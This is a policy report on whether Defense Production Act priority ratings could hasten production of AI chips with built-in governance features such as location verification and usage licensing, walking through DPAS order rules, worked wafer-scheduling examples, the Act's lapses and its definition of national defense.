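# Defense Production Act priority ratings for AI chips with built-in governance features

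## The chips, the scarce factory steps and the 1950 law

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 United States law that lets the President direct and finance industrial production for national defense. Under its best-known power, the government can put a priority rating on a contract. A supplier in the United States must then normally accept that contract and fill it ahead of commercial orders. Federal agencies use this power mostly for defense, but in principle it could also cover accelerators, the chips companies use to train and run AI models.

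Some AI policy researchers want accelerators to have features that would let an outside party, such as a regulator or a treaty inspectorate, verify or limit how or where the chips run. This report calls such accelerators "governance-equipped chips"; the technical literature uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for the features. Very few companies can make accelerators, and they would probably make governance-equipped chips on the same lines as the rest. This raises the question of whether a priority rating could bring governance-equipped chips out sooner.

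### What the features do, and which ones exist

Consumer devices already have similar features. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorized applications. The three features that matter most here for AI chips are location verification, signed usage licences, and attestation of the work a chip is running.

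Location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in the silicon, and the server times the reply. Signals cover at most about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer without obtaining the key. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 governance mechanisms for engineering readiness and classed the software version of location verification as "near-term". Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A hardware version with strong tamper resistance still needs research.

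A weaker form is on the market. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI accelerator field, made a service called Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers install a software agent on their servers that streams readings from the chips to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's tracking software estimates the chips' location from those readings and from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the service. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the coverage at more than 100,000 chips. That is about half of one percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a count cited in Koopmanschap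 and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds makes the association's objection hard to sustain, at least for customers who cooperate.

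A signed usage licence is more intrusive. The chip holds a usage allowance that runs down as it computes. To top it up, the owner needs a licence signed by a licensing authority, which the chip checks against a public key fixed in its hardware. Without a valid licence, the chip slows down or stops. Each request contains a new random number so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. In one design Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip each protect a piece of essential logic. At about 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100. Another design would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance.

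The mechanisms therefore need little extra silicon, but the engineering is immature. Ansari classifies licensing that could withstand a hostile state as "requires R&D", and cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip governance mechanisms. Nvidia's tracking software is not a substitute, because it cannot disable a chip or alter its behaviour (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). The closest commercial equivalent is probably the processors Intel has sold with features that customers pay to unlock.

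Attestation means that a chip produces a signed report about its own state, which a distant party can check. This exists in part. The H100 has secret keys fused in at manufacture and starts only with validly signed firmware. On Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Fleet Intelligence can confirm that the parts are genuine and their configuration intact, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). But a treaty inspector would want to know what the chip computed, for instance whether a training run stayed under an agreed limit. Ansari rates that kind of attestation as a research task too, chiefly because protected computing on the H100 covers one chip at a time, while a large training run uses thousands. Newer chips may have narrowed this gap.

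The effect of a priority rating therefore depends largely on how strictly "governance-equipped" is defined. Under a loose definition, an ordinary Blackwell accelerator with Nvidia's agent on the server already qualifies, so speeding up governance-equipped chips means speeding up ordinary ones. If the definition requires a tamper-resistant licensing circuit, there is no product to order yet.

### One accelerator, from design to server

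Nvidia designs its accelerators in California but owns no factory to make them. It sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips for other firms). TSMC builds the circuits on leading-node wafers, which are silicon discs processed with the most advanced technology in volume use, and then cuts the wafers into processor dies. It needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines for the finest patterns, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them.

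The dies need high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that sit beside the processor. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory stacks into one accelerator. TSMC dominates this step as well, with a process called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron, both Taiwanese, assemble the servers. In April 2025 Nvidia announced plans for plants in Texas with both companies, according to hirado.hu's *Donald Trump gyorsított engedélyezési eljárásról biztosított az Egyesült Államokban beruházást tervező minden* (2025).

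It is harder to establish which of these steps ran short in 2026 than who controls them. *Trump tweaks semiconductor policy with chip tariff* (Combs, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying in January of that year that American demand for AI chips "far outstrips supply". A few months earlier, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had called the chips "supply-constrained" worldwide. Nvidia answered that its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything", according to *'Doomer science fiction'* (Tom's Hardware, 2025). All three had an interest in the matter, because Warren and Carson were promoting bills on chip exports and Nvidia was defending its exports. They were also talking about finished chips, so their statements do not show which step was the bottleneck. The industry's concentration narrows the possibilities, because a shortage of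 wafers or packaging at TSMC, or of high-bandwidth memory at the three memory makers, would hold up nearly every accelerator at once.

A priority rating is useful only when there is a queue. If TSMC had free wafer and packaging slots, a government that wanted governance-equipped chips could buy them without a rating. The case for using the Act rests on the assumption that other customers have already taken those slots.

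### Why anyone would want them quickly

The main reason to hurry is that an international agreement on AI might depend on such chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. The drafters chose this heavy-handed arrangement because today's chips have only limited security mechanisms. They suggest that better hardware might let governments supervise chips remotely and leave them where they are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists possible controls on manufacturing, including requiring governance mechanisms in new AI chips and checking that they are there.

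*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues for starting research early because hardware takes a long time to develop and can't be improvised in a crisis. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop metering and licensing circuits, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the chips were in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a lead time of at least two years, before mass production, for special chips that can run AI models but are impractical for training them. Ansari adds that such controls are practical only while a handful of firms make the world's advanced chips, and that this period may end before the research is finished.

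Much of the delay in these figures comes from design and testing, before any factory receives an order, when a place at the head of TSMC's queue is of little use. The Act could help more in the later years, because a treaty would need large numbers of the new chips, which would compete with commercial accelerators for the same wafers and packaging.

Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement does not have to wait for new chips. For chips in monitored sites, they regard inspectors, cameras, power measurements and, as a last resort, switching off the whole facility as technically sufficient. They also think reliable checks on chip activity make supervision cheaper and let permitted work continue, which makes governments more likely to sign. That is a reason to want the new chips early, though a weaker one than if verification were impossible without them.

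No international agreement in force requires governance-equipped chips. Ansari describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. The closest US measure is the Chip Security Act, which was still a bill in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense authorization act, which had not yet passed. The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism for tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad.

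Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may do little to create demand for new chip hardware. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 accepts "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism and calls for techniques that are already feasible on the day of enactment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes both passages. That version also left out any duty to build location tracking or remote shutdown into chips, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). A chipmaker could probably comply through inspections or software like Fleet Intelligence. For now, a government that wants the more demanding features has no legal mandate for them and would have to create the demand itself, as a customer.

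### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. It modeled the Act on the two War Powers Acts that the federal government had used to run industry during the Second World War (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). The original Act had seven titles, four of which let the President requisition property, fix wages and prices, settle labor disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let those four lapse in 1953. Title I (priorities and allocations), Title III (expansion of productive capacity) and Title VII (definitions, information-gathering and other general provisions) survive, mostly under temporary authority that Congress has renewed more than 50 times and that currently runs to 11 December 2026.

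The surviving powers work in different ways. Title I lets the government rank orders at one of two levels, called DO and DX. A rated order goes ahead of unrated ones, and the supplier still makes the goods and gets paid for them. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) gives the example of a $489.4 million contract for General Motors to build 30,000 ventilators, for which the health department used this power in April 2020. Title I also lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities", for instance by reserving part of a factory's output for certain uses. Neither power adds manufacturing capacity. Title III can add it through loans, purchases, purchase commitments and equipment for private plants, but the President must normally determine first that industry cannot otherwise be expected to meet the need in time. A Title III loan might take some years to increase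 the supply of wafers, while a rating can change who receives them next month.

### Has anyone proposed this?

The closest published proposal is Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). It imagines that the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI, and recommends that the government also set up a project on verifying international agreements. That project would include a defense contract with Nvidia to design verification hardware, which the government could compel the company to prioritize under the Act. The contract would cover engineers' time but not wafers, memory or packaging. This may be the more useful request to make first, since much of the delay lies in design, but it would not shorten the wait for factory capacity. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that a literal reading of the Act might let the government monopolize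 computing resources for its own project, and that the feasibility of such measures is contested.

Other proposals use the same law or pursue the same goal, but not both. Dodge (2024) proposes using the Act to give the United States a publicly run cloud computing service, in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats an updated Act as a tool for governing AI in general. The GAIN AI Act, a bill, would have used export licences to put American buyers first in the queue for chips. Nvidia's lobbying helped keep it out of the 2025 defense package.

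The Act has also been linked to Nvidia's production for reasons unrelated to governance features. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the law as leverage to get Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive after he resigned. One official said the government could use it to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays both the report and the denial.

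None of these is a plan to give governance-equipped chips priority at the foundry or the packaging line. Any assessment of whether such a plan would work has to start with how the law operates and how chip companies schedule their orders.

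## What a priority rating does to a factory's order queue

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies Title I to industrial goods, including chips, through a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS). Rated orders are routine in military contracting and do not require a war or an emergency. According to the bureau's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), the Pentagon rates about 400,000 contracts a year, and its contractors pass the ratings on to their own suppliers in roughly 400,000 more orders.

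The Department of Commerce's *Step-by-Step Guide* outlines the procedure for suppliers. *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, records a July 2026 change to the rules, so some details may now differ from Commerce's guidance.

### Placing and accepting the order

Five departments and agencies can place rated orders under standing authority from Commerce: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration. Commerce can authorize other agencies or companies case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)*.

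An order counts as rated only if it has four elements:

- a priority rating
- a required delivery date
- a written or digital signature
- a statement that certifies the order for national defense use and tells the supplier to follow DPAS

The rating combines DO or DX with a symbol for the program that the order supports. DO-A1, for example, is a DO order for military aircraft, and A7 stands for defense electronics and communications equipment. The symbol does not affect the order's place in the queue. The delivery date must be an actual date, not "as soon as possible." If any required element is missing, the order is an ordinary one. If a supplier delays other customers' orders to fill it, the Act does not protect the supplier against their claims.

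An agency can add a rating to an ordinary order it has already placed at a plant. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2024) final rule, the order gets preference from the day the supplier receives the change.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the buyer can shorten this to 12 hours ahead of an imminent hazard, or to six hours in response to one. A chip plant may well need more than two or three weeks to determine whether it can meet a delivery date. If so, it must give its best estimate by the deadline and correct it later if necessary, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQ, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)*. It cannot make its acceptance conditional on materials being available.

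A supplier must normally accept a rated order, even if it has never dealt with the buyer before or already has commercial orders to fill. If it could not meet the requested delivery date even by delaying lower-priority work, it must reject that date and offer to accept the order for the earliest date it can meet.

A supplier may also refuse a rated order in a few cases, as long as it treats its customers alike. FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* page reproduces the list. A supplier may refuse if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale or payment, if it does not supply the item, or if accepting would breach another Commerce order under the Act. The exception for items it does not supply matters a good deal for chips with features that nobody sells yet. A supplier may also refuse a buyer that makes the same item itself, unless that buyer is the US government. A foundry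 that had taken on too much rated work therefore could not force a rival foundry to make the wafers for it.

The last ground for rejecting a rated order covers items that a company makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years. A cloud company that designed accelerators only for its own data centers could use this ground. If it had sold any in the past two years, it would have to accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in that period, whichever was greater.

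### How much other work has to move

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Preferential scheduling* (2020) requires a supplier to change its schedule "only when required delivery dates for rated orders cannot otherwise be met", so a rated order does not automatically go to the front of the line. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a company that has a DO order due on 3 June and then receives a DX order due on 15 July. If the company can meet both dates, it does not change its schedule, even though the DX order ranks higher.

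The delivery date therefore largely determines how disruptive a rated order is. Suppose a US chip plant starts 5,000 wafers a week, each wafer takes 18 weeks to process, and commercial customers have booked every start. An agency then places a rated order for 20,000 wafers, due in 30 weeks. Because the last wafers need 18 weeks of processing, the plant has 12 weeks to start them all. If it spreads the work evenly, it must start about 1,667 a week, a third of its capacity. If the agency can wait 50 weeks, the plant has 32 weeks to start the wafers and needs only 625 starts a week, an eighth of its capacity.

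| Rated order of 20,000 wafers due in | Weeks available for starts | Starts needed per week | Share of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 weeks | 4 | 5,000 | all of it |
| 30 weeks | 12 | about 1,667 | one third |
| 50 weeks | 32 | 625 | one eighth |

The plant needs at least 22 weeks to fill this order with newly started wafers. If the order were due in 20 weeks, the plant would have two weeks to start wafers and could start only 10,000, even if it did nothing else. It would have to reject that date and offer week 22.

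In all three rows of the table, the plant moves 20,000 commercial wafers to later slots. When the rated order has a later due date, it takes fewer slots each week, so the plant's other customers keep most of their weekly supply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that buyers cannot use rated orders to get goods earlier than they need them or, with some exceptions, in larger quantities than they need. Without an agreement requiring governance-equipped chips, an agency would have trouble justifying why it needed 20,000 wafers of them in 22 weeks rather than 50. A signed treaty with a start date would make the earlier delivery much easier to justify.

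### When the plant already has rated orders

All DO orders have equal priority, whatever program they support. A supplier must reject a new DO order if its requested delivery date would interfere with the delivery of any rated order the supplier has already accepted, and must offer the earliest date that would not.

Suppose that earlier DO orders take up 4,000 of the invented plant's 5,000 weekly starts for the next half year, with no slack in their delivery dates. A new DO order for 20,000 wafers can then displace only the remaining 1,000 commercial starts a week. The plant needs 20 weeks to start the whole order and another 18 to finish it, so it has to offer delivery in week 38 instead of week 30. If earlier DO orders fill all 5,000 starts, the new order has to wait until they leave room, but its rating still puts it ahead of commercial customers for the first slots that open up.

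A DX order could meet the 30-week date. Each week, the plant would give it all 1,000 commercial starts and another 667 from the DO orders, whose buyers would get their wafers late. Only DX orders that the plant had accepted earlier could delay it.

DX ratings are hard to get, however. They need approval from a senior official, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to FEMA's guide for contractors (FEMA). The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense had approved every DX rating in use in 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A list from the Department of Defense (2022) has just 16 entries, including the Trident, Minuteman III and Sentinel nuclear missile programs, the B-2 bomber, missile defense, and five kinds of presidential aircraft and helicopter.

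The Pentagon has at times shortened the list further. Inside Defense reported that Kenneth Krieg, then the department's acquisition chief, removed DX ratings from more than a dozen weapon programs so that the most pressing needs would be met first. DX orders cannot displace each other, so the rating is worth less when more programs have it. Chips for verifying an AI agreement would probably get a DX rating only if the Secretary of Defense thought them about as urgent as the nuclear deterrent.

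The higher DX rating may not be necessary. If the queue for accelerators consists mostly of commercial orders, a DO rating is enough to put an order ahead of them. DX would matter if the Pentagon, or several agencies at once, began placing large rated orders for the same chips.

Conflicts can also arise after a supplier has accepted several rated orders, for instance if a machine breaks down. Among orders of equal priority, the supplier first fills the one with the earliest delivery date. If two are due on the same day, it first fills the one it received earlier.

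### Production lines that cannot swap work

A plant has to reschedule only work that competes with the rated order. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a facility with two lines that make different products, use different materials and cannot take over each other's work. When a rated order arrives for a product from Line A, the company may have to move other Line A orders, but it does not have to reschedule Line B.

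This protects customers whose chips have nothing to do with accelerators. It also means a plant's total output can be a misleading guide to what a rating would achieve. Suppose the invented plant has one line that starts 3,000 wafers a week and can make accelerators, and another that starts 2,000 and cannot. The order due in 30 weeks would still need about 1,667 starts a week, but that would be more than half of the first line's capacity. The earliest delivery date would slip from week 22 to about week 25, and spare capacity on the second line would not help. Nearly all of the disruption would fall on ordinary accelerators, because they are made on the same line as the governance-equipped ones.

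### Passing the rating on to suppliers

A wafer plant that prioritizes an order can still miss the delivery date if its suppliers don't prioritize what it needs to fill that order. Under the DPAS flow-down rule, a company filling a rated order must therefore put the same rating on its orders to US suppliers for whatever it needs, and those suppliers must do the same. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must also use a DO-A3 rating to buy the semiconductors for it. The rule doesn't cover orders to foreign suppliers, because DPAS has no force abroad.

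For an accelerator made in the United States, the rating would cover the materials that go into the chip, including the share that normally ends up as scrap. A chip designer could presumably place rated orders for enough wafers to allow for the usual number of defective dies. Spare parts and repair supplies for the plant's machines also qualify, under a separate program symbol. Orders below $125,000 or half of the government's "simplified acquisition threshold", whichever is higher, don't need a rating if the supplier will deliver on time without one.

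A company with both government and commercial customers can put rated and unrated quantities in a single purchase order if it labels them separately. It can also fill a rated order from stock, then replace what it used by placing its own rated order within 90 days. The replacement order can have only a DO rating, even if the original was DX. An accelerator company with finished chips in its warehouse could deliver quickly to an agency and get some help restocking.

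### What the government pays

A supplier may not charge a rated buyer more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the supplier does not have to offer lower prices or better terms either. If meeting the delivery date raises the supplier's costs, for example because it has to buy materials at a higher price, it can include the extra costs in the price. A foundry that normally charges commercial customers extra for rushed work could presumably charge the agency the same premium.

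In a shortage, a rating can still save an agency money, because it secures production slots at the price other companies are already paying, when the agency might otherwise have to outbid them. A rating comes with no funding, so the agency still needs the full sum. At a hypothetical price of $20,000 a wafer, the order for 20,000 wafers would cost $400 million.

### Late deliveries and refusals

If a supplier finds after accepting a rated order that it will deliver late, it must tell the customer at once, explain why and give a new date. It must confirm a spoken notice in writing within one working day. It must also deliver any part of the order that it can on time.

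Anyone involved in a rated order, including a supplier several steps down the chain, can ask for "special priorities assistance". Officials can look for another source, settle a conflict between orders, or find out from companies in the chain what is causing a delay. If everyone agrees on a schedule that doesn't disrupt other rated orders, Commerce can record it in a letter of understanding.

Commerce can also issue a directive, a stronger tool that orders a company to deliver an item or take some other action by a set time. Unless Commerce specifies otherwise, a directive takes precedence over every DO and DX order at the company. A chip program without a DX rating could in principle use one to get ahead of a backlog of rated orders. But the company cannot use the directive to obtain anything from its own suppliers unless Commerce expressly allows it, so a directive to a wafer plant would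 not relieve a memory shortage.

If a supplier refuses a rated order, the buyer should ask for the reason in writing. If the reason is a permitted one, the buyer looks for another supplier first; otherwise it takes the matter to Commerce. Willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large chipmaker, but the prospect of prison would presumably do more to deter its executives.

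A chipmaker that wanted to resist a rated order would probably not refuse it openly. It could accept the order but quote a late delivery date, arguing that processing takes longer than the agency thinks or that its machines are unsuitable. Commerce has some defense against this because companies must keep detailed records of rated transactions for at least three years and produce them on demand. But officials would still need to understand a chip plant well enough to tell a real constraint from an excuse.

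### Which delays a rating can shorten

If commercial customers had booked every start at the invented plant for the next 52 weeks, an unrated order for 20,000 wafers would wait a year for its first slot. Even if it then had the whole plant to itself, it would need four weeks of starts and 18 weeks of processing, and would finish in week 74. A rated order could finish in week 22 if the agency needed the wafers by then. The rating would save the 52 weeks spent waiting for a slot.

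A priority rating could shorten the 18 weeks of processing slightly if wafers spend part of that time waiting between machines, because the plant could let the rated ones through first. The work on each machine would still take as long as before.

An important exception is that a plant must hand over goods it is already processing or has ready to ship for commercial customers if the delivery date requires it. With 5,000 starts a week and 18 weeks of processing, the hypothetical plant has 90,000 wafers in progress at any time. If they were all for the chip the agency wanted, the plant could deliver 20,000 in four weeks by redirecting wafers as it finished them.

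Redirecting wafers works only for a chip already in production. An ordinary Nvidia accelerator with tracking software on its server would qualify if the government counted it as governance-equipped. A new chip with a built-in licensing circuit would have no wafers to redirect, so the agency would have to wait the full 18 weeks after the first wafer start.

Someone has to design and test the chip before the factory can start making it. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take longer than any wait in this example. An agency could place a rated contract for the design work, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, because DPAS covers services as well as goods. A design firm would then have to put the project ahead of its commercial ones if it could not otherwise meet the deadline. But the Act excludes employment contracts, so the government could not use a rating to make engineers take or keep a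 job. The engineers would also still have to solve the same technical problems.

A rating on wafers also does not give the plant more machines. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company cannot use rated orders to buy production equipment or expand a plant unless Commerce or an agency with delegated authority specifically allows it. With that permission, the plant could get ahead of other buyers in a US toolmaker's queue, but it could not start more than 5,000 wafers a week until the machines were built and installed.

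## Whether governance-equipped chips count as national defense

Under the Act, an order gets priority because of the program it supports, so adding a location check or a licensing circuit does not make a chip a national defense item. The same accelerator might qualify for a rating in an Air Force data center but not in a bank's.

A valid rating on an order for governance-equipped chips depends on five premises:

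1. The priority powers are in force when the agency places the order.
2. The chips support a program that fits the Act's definition of "national defense".
3. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has determined in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.
4. Commerce, or an agency with authority delegated from Commerce, has authorized the rating.
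5. A court would not set the rating aside.

On 1 December 2026, the Defense Production Act's priority powers were in force but due to expire ten days later. Getting a Secretary's signature and an authorization from Commerce depends mostly on political will. A treaty program is more likely to fail because it doesn't meet the Act's definition of "national defense", or because a court rules against it.

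### Expiry dates and lapses

Title I is temporary law and lapsed on 1 October 2025, when a six-year extension ran out at the start of a government shutdown. *Public Law 119-37* (U.S. Congress, 2025) ended the shutdown on 12 November and revived the Act until 30 January 2026. In December 2025, the annual defense authorization act extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The only other lapse the research service mentions from the past 40 years ran from October 1990 to August 1991.

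Congress most recently extended the Act in H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding law. The Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The President signed it on 2 September 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). In the House-approved text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Section 2004 replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the Act's termination clause. Government funding expires on the same day under a different section, so a new funding law would extend the Act only if Congress included a separate clause for it.

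At the start of December, Congress had not agreed on funding past the 11th, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) described another stopgap as the most likely outcome. The White House suggested running it to 31 March 2027, while the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee preferred February, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The new defense authorization act could also carry an extension, as the last one did. In early November, Congress still had to deal with that bill, according to McDaniel and Simon's *GOP's lame-duck clock is ticking* (2026).

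Filling a chip order can take longer than a short extension lasts. The period from 11 December to 31 March is less than 16 weeks, and the hypothetical plant in the earlier examples needed at least 22 weeks to fill its order. Even if an agency placed the order on the first day of such an extension, the powers behind the rating could expire while the wafers were still in the plant.

The purchase would survive a lapse because the Act's termination section preserves contracts and other obligations that the government entered into under the Act before it expired. Whether the order would keep its priority is less clear. The government could argue that the duty to schedule the order first is one of the surviving obligations. A chipmaker that wanted to fill commercial orders first could answer that this duty comes from the DPAS regulation, which would no longer have Title I as its legal authority.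 The criminal penalty for refusing a rated order is also in Title I, so the government would have less leverage in the dispute. The chipmaker would also have no power under the Act to put ratings on new orders to its own suppliers.

If the Defense Production Act lapses, military orders can still get priority under older laws. President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order letting agencies use those laws for the armed forces in January 1991, during the longer lapse and days before the Gulf War began. One of them, the Selective Service Act, covers goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for military use or for the nuclear weapons program. DPAS still cites these laws as part of its authority. An order for a military data center could get priority under them, but an order for a civilian treaty program probably could not.

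Four provisions of the Act never expire. Section 104 bars the President from using the Act to control wages or prices without further authority from Congress. Section 721 provides for government review of foreign investments. The other two would be more useful to a chip program:

- Section 707 protects a company from damages if it breaks another contract because it complied with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds that order invalid.
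- Section 708 lets competing companies make voluntary agreements to help with national defense, with some protection from antitrust law.

In June 2026 President Trump used the voluntary-agreement power for munitions, citing fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A similar agreement could let chip companies plan verification hardware together during a lapse, but it would not give any order priority.

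### How the Act defines national defense

The 1950 definition covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, other agencies substantially concerned with defense, and military aid to allies. Congress has since widened it several times. It added emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A 2009 law added homeland security and help for other countries' critical infrastructure. The definition now covers:

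- military production and construction, and the same for energy
- assistance to any foreign nation, if it is military or concerns critical infrastructure
- homeland security
- stockpiling
- space
- emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law
- protecting and restoring critical infrastructure
- "any directly related activity"

The Act's definition of national defense does not list AI, arms control or treaty verification, so a treaty program would have to fit under one of the existing headings. Some of these are narrower than their names suggest. The Act describes homeland security in terms of preventing terrorism and recovering from it. Critical infrastructure means systems so vital to the United States that losing them would badly damage national security, including economic security and public health.

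Emergency preparedness is broader. Under the Stafford Act, it means preparing for a hazard or minimizing its effects on civilians, and it includes buying materials in advance. A hazard can be a natural disaster, an accident, or a "man-caused event."

### Three programs tested against the definition

| Chips for | Best fit in the definition | Who would make the determination |
|---|---|---|
| Military data centers | Military production | Secretary of Defense |
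| Commercial clouds under an AI treaty | Emergency preparedness, or protecting critical infrastructure | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| A treaty partner abroad | Military or critical infrastructure assistance | Secretary of Defense or Homeland Security |

Chips for military data centers almost certainly count as national defense. The Pentagon already rates orders for defense electronics, so it would not need a new definition of national defense to cover them. A commercial cloud company with a rated Pentagon contract could also pass the rating on to its suppliers for chips it needs for that contract, but not for chips it buys for other customers.

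However, the Pentagon can give priority ratings only to orders for chips it needs, and a treaty program would need far more. Military buyers may also not want the governance features, because an outside party could use them to slow down or switch off the chips during a war.

The case for commercial clouds is much more open to dispute. Emergency preparedness is probably the part of the national defense definition that fits best. If the government regards a disaster caused by AI as a hazard, it could describe the chips as materials it is buying in advance to protect civilians. An opponent would answer that the chips are meant to prevent the disaster, whereas the Stafford Act's definition covers preparing for a hazard and limiting its effects. The government could reply that a chip that stops a dangerous training run partway through does limit the effects.

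Critical infrastructure is a weaker basis for treating these chips as national defense. Large data centers may well be vital enough to qualify, but the governance features are mainly meant to protect people outside them from what happens inside. The government would have to argue that it was protecting power grids, banks or hospitals from AI systems running in those data centers. That argument is coherent, but it makes the link to any particular chip order less direct.

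The buyer would also matter. If an agency bought the chips and installed them in commercial data centers for treaty inspectors to use, the purchase would look like a government program. If cloud companies bought them for ordinary business and the treaty only required certain features, the purchase would look like ordinary commerce under a safety rule, much as a new car does not become a national defense item because it must have airbags.

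Congress could remove most of this doubt by stating, in the law that implements the treaty, that verification hardware counts as national defense under the Act. A treaty program would probably need money from Congress anyway, so the executive branch could request both at once.

Chips sent to an ally's armed forces could qualify because the definition expressly covers military assistance. The case is harder to make for civilian data centers abroad. The words "any foreign nation" do not exclude rivals, but the Act defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States, so the government would have to argue that a data center in another country was vital to American security, perhaps because an unmonitored training run there could harm Americans.

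That argument would matter most for China, since an agreement to limit advanced AI would achieve little without Chinese participation. But a Secretary would have to sign a determination that putting Chinese data centers ahead of American customers promotes US national defense. The definition may allow that, but it is hard to imagine any recent administration signing one.

### Civilian precedents and the objection to them

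Presidents have used Title I for civilian needs. In January 2001, President Clinton and then George W. Bush relied partly on the Act to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to PG&E, a California utility close to bankruptcy. The government later used the Act to support orders for COVID-19 vaccines, and in 2022 the Biden administration used it during a baby formula shortage.

The infant formula case is the closest to the commercial cloud program. The administration let two private manufacturers, Abbott and Reckitt, use ratings to get priority from their suppliers for ingredients and other materials. The formula went to ordinary families, and the government did not have to buy it. Cloud companies could ask for the same treatment. But the formula shortage was an immediate threat to infants' health, and the government expected it to end within months. A treaty program would last for years,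 and the danger it addressed would still be disputed.

President Biden also applied the Act to AI itself in an October 2023 executive order, which used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. The order is evidence that his administration was willing to treat advanced AI as a national defense matter. But it did not give any company's purchase orders priority over another's, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

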